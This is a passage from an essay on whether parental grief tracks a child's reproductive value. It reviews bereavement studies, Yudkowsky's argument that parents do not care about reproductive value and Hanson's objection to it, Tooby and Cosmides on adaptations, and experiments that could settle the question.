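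Studies of real bereavement find that the child's age matters, but they don't establish the shape of the relationship. In *Couples at risk following the death of their child*, Wijngaards-de Meij, Stroebe and colleagues (2005) questioned 219 couples 6, 13 and 20 months after the death. The child's age was among the main predictors of grief, along with the cause and unexpectedness of the death and the number of remaining children. It was not a main predictor of depression, which depended more on each parent's gender, religion and use of professional help. The role of the remaining children fits the idea that parents grieve more when they lose a larger share of their reproductive prospects, but other children may also ease grief by giving parents company and a sense of purpose.

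The imaginary children in Crawford's study all died in a car accident, so research on accidental deaths is the closest match. Champion and Kilcullen (2023), in *Complicated Grief Following the Traumatic Loss of a Child*, reviewed seven studies of parents who had lost a child that way. They grouped the factors linked to worse outcomes under six themes, which included lack of support and time since the death but not the child's age. This is weak evidence that age doesn't matter, because four of the seven studies concerned mass disasters, and in one of these, a military training accident, the dead were presumably all young adults.

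*Prolonged grief during and beyond the pandemic*, a British survey of people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that grief symptoms were slightly worse when the person who died was younger. But the survey covered every kind of relationship and included very few bereaved parents, so it mostly shows that people mourn an early death more than a late one.

Andrews, Altman and colleagues (2021) tested evolutionary predictions directly in *An evolutionary approach to grief-related rumination*. They used a questionnaire to ask 619 people who had sought help for grief how much they went over the causes of the death and how much they thought about where to put their time and effort now. The answers varied with the age of the person who died and the age of the griever. Older grievers spent less time than younger ones thinking about the causes of their own children's deaths, and more time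 thinking about the causes of other losses, such as the deaths of young relatives.

The finding that older parents ruminate less does not necessarily contradict the prediction of Crawford's group that they should grieve more, because rumination is only one part of grief. Understanding why a child died is most useful to a parent who will raise more children, so younger parents have more reason to dwell on it. Andrews and colleagues therefore regard the pattern as consistent with inclusive fitness theory. But if the theory is compatible with older parents both grieving more and ruminating less, evidence of either kind supports it only modestly.

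Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Crawford's experiment. It also seems that nobody has measured the grief of bereaved parents across the same range of children's ages and compared it with a forager population's reproductive values.

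## Yudkowsky's argument that parents do not care about reproductive value

Yudkowsky argues that if Canadians' grief fits the birth and death rates of the !Kung better than those of Canada, parents don't value children for their reproductive prospects, even subconsciously. He treats the gap between the two correlations as real, but with only ten data points, it may be partly chance.

### From the journal to the blog

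Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, learned of the study from Robert Wright's one-paragraph summary in *The Moral Animal*, a popular book on evolutionary psychology. Wright calls the match with the !Kung curve "nearly perfect" and mentions none of its limitations.

On 12 February 2009, Yudkowsky cited the result on Overcoming Bias, a blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote for. When a reader asked whether the experiment was real, he replied that it was, but that he had read only a summary. The next day he published *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, in which he quoted Wright's paragraph and again admitted that he hadn't read the paper. After a reader found a paywalled copy, he added a note that the basics seemed to check out. By then he had already stated the core of his argument, which he had based on Wright's account.

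*Seq Rerun An Especially Elegant Evpsych Experiment*, a later notice inviting people to reread the post, dates it to 13 February 2009, and a comment under the original is dated two days later. Some references give the year as 2008.

### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. A brain that pursues a goal recalculates how to reach it when circumstances change.
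2. If parental grief served the goal of reproductive value, consciously or subconsciously, Canadians' grief would therefore follow Canadian reproductive value.
3. Their grief follows !Kung reproductive value more closely.
4. Grief therefore doesn't serve that goal. It is an adaptation that selection fitted to earlier conditions, and it still runs.
5. Parents care about children for their own sake. The fact that children carry their parents' genes explains why such parents exist, but it isn't what the parents care about.

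He had illustrated the first step the day before with managers who are rude to subordinates. Suppose rudeness evolved because it once signaled high status. If people now simply act on that inherited tendency, they may be just as rude when they post anonymously online, where they have no status to gain. But if they are rude to look important, they should be rude only in front of people they want to impress, and the style of rudeness should vary between cultures.

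The grief post was part of an argument with Hanson about how cynical to be about human motives. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)*, wrote that evolutionary psychologists are entirely cynical about why an emotion exists, but don't usually deny that people feel it. If you love your partner's mind, such a psychologist might check in ten years whether your admiration has faded along with your partner's looks, but wouldn't normally conclude that you had only ever wanted the body. Hanson replied that he tended to discuss more distant causes of behavior, while Yudkowsky discussed more immediate ones.

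Yudkowsky argued for a sharper division between evolutionary causes and a person's own motives. Natural selection shaped parental grief over many generations and can't adjust it when a family moves to Vancouver, whereas a person can change plans in an afternoon. He added that if an evolutionary origin revealed a hidden motive, he might as well accuse a supermarket clerk of seeing the groceries correctly only to maximize inclusive fitness. Vision evolved because it helped ancestors reproduce, but the clerk is only trying to pack the groceries.

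The supermarket example is a good objection to inferring a motive from an evolutionary origin. The philosopher David Buller raised the same objection against evolutionary psychologists. Hagen, in *Response to Buller*, agrees that the inference is a mistake but denies that most of his colleagues make it. However, rejecting the inference doesn't establish what parents do want, so Yudkowsky needs the evidence from the grief curve.

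### Past costs and future children

Yudkowsky also argues that grief has nothing to do with the resources parents have already put into a child. Economists call these a sunk cost because no later decision can recover them. Selection favors feelings according to their effect on later reproduction, so the food a child ate last year should make no difference. People do take sunk costs into account, and Yudkowsky suggests that this tendency may keep us from changing plans too often or may be a by-product of the pain we feel at waste.

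The fall in grief after childhood supports Yudkowsky. Parents have invested at least as much in a 30-year-old as in a 10-year-old, so grief that followed past investment would not decline. If total investment rises evenly until age 15 and then stays level, its correlation with the reproductive value of Hadza women across the study's ten ages is only 0.19. It could therefore hardly produce a grief curve that correlates at 0.92 with reproductive value in a forager population.

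The claim that grief has "nothing to do with past investment" is too strong. Past investment and reproductive value both rise during childhood, so the rising part of the curve can't separate their effects on grief. Parents might grieve partly for the years they have given and partly for the years the child has lost. A rule of this kind, in which the parents' bond grows with time, fits the Hadza curve about as well as the Canadians' grief fits the !Kung curve.

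### Why old conditions explain present feelings

The theory behind the fourth step comes from *The Past Explains the Present*, which the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides published in 1990, a year after the grief study and in the same journal. They argued that present conditions can't explain why an organism has the adaptations it has. An individual receives its genes at conception, after selection has acted on its ancestors, so selection today affects only later generations. A trait may still help people reproduce, but only because today's world resembles the world in which the trait evolved in the relevant ways.

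They were arguing against researchers who measured whether behavior raises fitness now. The biologist Austin Hughes had called explaining present behavior by past advantages "very weak methodologically." Robin Dunbar suggested that varied customs might all follow from one underlying rule, such as raising as many offspring to maturity as possible. On that view, behavior should change whenever the best way to reproduce changes, so grief in Canada should track Canadian reproductive value.

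Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the disagreement with Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that raised unrelated children together from infancy. As adults, these children showed little sexual interest in one another. Under ancestral conditions, children who grew up together were usually siblings, so a mechanism that dampened attraction between them prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz, the same mechanism ruled out suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that the avoidance must raise fitness could look for a local benefit, such as strangers being easier to deceive. But the researcher could always think of another benefit, so failing to find one would never count against the assumption.

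Opponents of Tooby and Cosmides could point out that humans have reproduced very successfully, with the population growing from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. Tooby and Cosmides reply that better food production and medicine account for most or all of this growth, which could hide the failure of many other mechanisms. By preventing child deaths, the same improvements also removed most of the early rise in reproductive value. Grief that fitted the old death rates could therefore become outdated even as the population grew.

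### Could a parent pursue fitness at all?

Tooby and Cosmides call humans "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". They also argue that an all-purpose fitness-maximizer, an organism that adjusts its behavior to maximize fitness in any environment, can't exist. An organism needs cues to predict the outcomes of its decisions, but the same cue may predict different outcomes in different environments. For example, children who grow up together are usually siblings in an ordinary family, but usually not in a kibbutz. Since no cue is reliable in every environment, no decision rule can be reliable in every environment either.

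People can't observe the fitness consequences of an action when they take it. The share of energy that a six-month-old's body uses for immune defense might affect whether that person has a child at 42, but the infant has no way to know which share is best. Selection instead produced minds that seek things that used to accompany fitness. Sweetness once indicated nourishment, so people enjoy saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Similarly, a parent can't see how many children a daughter will have, but can see her age, size and health, which would have been useful guides for most of human history.

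Unlike Tooby and Cosmides, Yudkowsky holds in *Thou Art Godshatter* that an organism could in principle reason about everything in terms of reproduction, but that evolution wasn't intelligent enough to build one. He seems to be right that such an organism is possible. Tooby and Cosmides rule out an organism that succeeds in every conceivable environment, but a parent who wanted descendants would only have to cope with the actual one, and could look up Canadian birth rates in a library.

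People's behavior is stronger evidence than the grief curve that most people don't have reproduction as an overriding goal. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged more than ten children. The Hutterites' neighbors have shown little interest in copying them, and prosperous people generally have far fewer children than they could afford. This leaves open whether reproduction is one goal among many.

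The theory also points to a weakness in the argument from grief, because evolved rules can respond to present conditions without any goal. Tooby and Cosmides describe a cleaner fish that usually begins life as a female and becomes a male when it is the largest fish in its group. The fish does this without planning to have more offspring. Parental attachment might adjust to local death rates in the same way, so even if Canadians' grief had matched Canadian reproductive values, that would not have shown that parents care about reproductive value.

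### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought the fifth step didn't follow. In the comments, he pointed out that grief might fail to adjust to one feature of modern life and still depend on things other than concern for the child's own sake.

Yudkowsky replied with a narrower claim. He accepted that parents might respond to features of their children without realizing it, such as by giving more attention to a child with better chances in life or grieving less for one who was already sick. He maintained only that the experiment is evidence against an ulterior motive concerning reproductive value that is represented in the parent's mind, whether consciously or subconsciously. He asked what would count as evidence against such a motive if this experiment did not.

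Hanson answered that Yudkowsky offered only two extremes, that parents care solely for the child's own sake or that they pursue reproductive value intelligently. Evidence that parents don't pursue reproductive value intelligently doesn't establish that they care solely for the child's sake.

Hanson is right about the logic. A father might have ulterior motives, such as wanting company in old age, someone to take over the farm, or the respect that comes with a successful son. None of these requires grief to follow Canadian reproductive value, so a poor fit between the two doesn't exclude them. Wanting grandchildren is closer to the disputed motive, and many parents would admit to it.

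The narrower claim is more plausible, but it doesn't support everything in the post. Yudkowsky had written the day before that a parent truly cares if the grief is real, unconditional and not for the sake of something else. If parents grieve less for a sick child, their grief isn't unconditional in every sense. But they may still love the child for his own sake, because a feature can affect how much we care about someone without being the thing we care about. For example, people often love a friend more because she is funny, but they usually still care about her for her own sake.

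### A mistaken estimate or no goal

Another commenter on the post accepted the evidence but suggested that Canadians may pursue reproductive value and miscalculate it, using a subconscious calculation that suits foragers. This challenges the second step, because people can have a goal and be badly wrong about how to reach it. For example, someone who wants to stay alive may fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous per mile.

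Two explanations fit the grief curve equally well. Parents may estimate a child's prospects using forager death rates and grieve in proportion to the estimate, or they may have a response to age that evolved under those death rates and involves no estimate. It seems odd that Canadians would assume forager death rates when they can see that nearly every baby grows up, but people keep many mistaken beliefs about risk.

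To separate them, a researcher has to change what people know about the child's reproductive prospects while keeping age the same. The two explanations then make different predictions:

| Change | Mistaken estimate of reproductive value | Evolved response to age, with no such goal |
|---|---|---|
| The child is known to be infertile | Grief falls sharply | Grief changes little |
| Subjects read that 99% of children survive | Grief rises less during childhood | The curve changes little |
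| Subjects have seen many children die | Grief rises more steeply | The curve may also steepen, if deaths nearby were an ancestral cue |

Infertility gives the clearest contrast. In the earlier invented example of comparative judgment, 84% of subjects chose a 10-year-old over a newborn, putting them 1.0 apart on the grief scale. Suppose the subjects now learn that the 10-year-old could never have had children. His reproductive value is zero, so if grief followed reproductive value, most subjects should switch to the newborn. If 76% still chose the 10-year-old, the distance would have fallen only to about 0.7. Reproductive prospects might then have some influence on grief, but they clearly wouldn't be the only influence.

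Yudkowsky had already written that he would be very disturbed to learn that parents generally felt no grief for a child they believed to be sterile. His view therefore makes a prediction that could turn out to be false, although most people would be astonished if it did.

A smaller drop would be harder to interpret. Subjects might assume that an infertile child is generally unhealthy, or that the parents had already mourned the grandchildren they would never have. It would help to compare the infertile child with one who had an equally serious condition that didn't affect fertility. If grief fell by the same amount for both, reproduction would probably not be the reason. Each subject should also judge only one version of the child, since anyone asked about a fertile boy and then an infertile one would guess the study's purpose.

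If a child's infertility made no difference to the parent's grief, one could still suggest that a subconscious process calculates reproductive value but is unaffected by the news. In the essay to which Hagen replies, Buller distinguishes two kinds of unconscious state. Pat may be jealous without admitting it, and that jealousy is a motive that can explain what Pat does. The brain also calculates depth from the images on the two retinas, but nobody would call that calculation a motive. A calculation of reproductive value that ignored everything the parent learned about the child's fertility would be much more like depth perception. Calling it a mistaken pursuit of reproductive value would add nothing to Yudkowsky's description of it as an adaptation.

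Adoption provides a rough test of whether parents have a related goal, increasing their own inclusive fitness. An unrelated adopted child may have high reproductive value but does not pass on the adoptive parents' genes. Parents with that goal would have little reason to grieve for such a child, yet adoptive parents plainly do. One commenter suggested checking whether adopted children suffer more abuse than others. If they do, parental feeling may depend partly on kinship, but that could come from an evolved response to cues such as caring for a child from birth, without the parents having any goal of spreading their genes.
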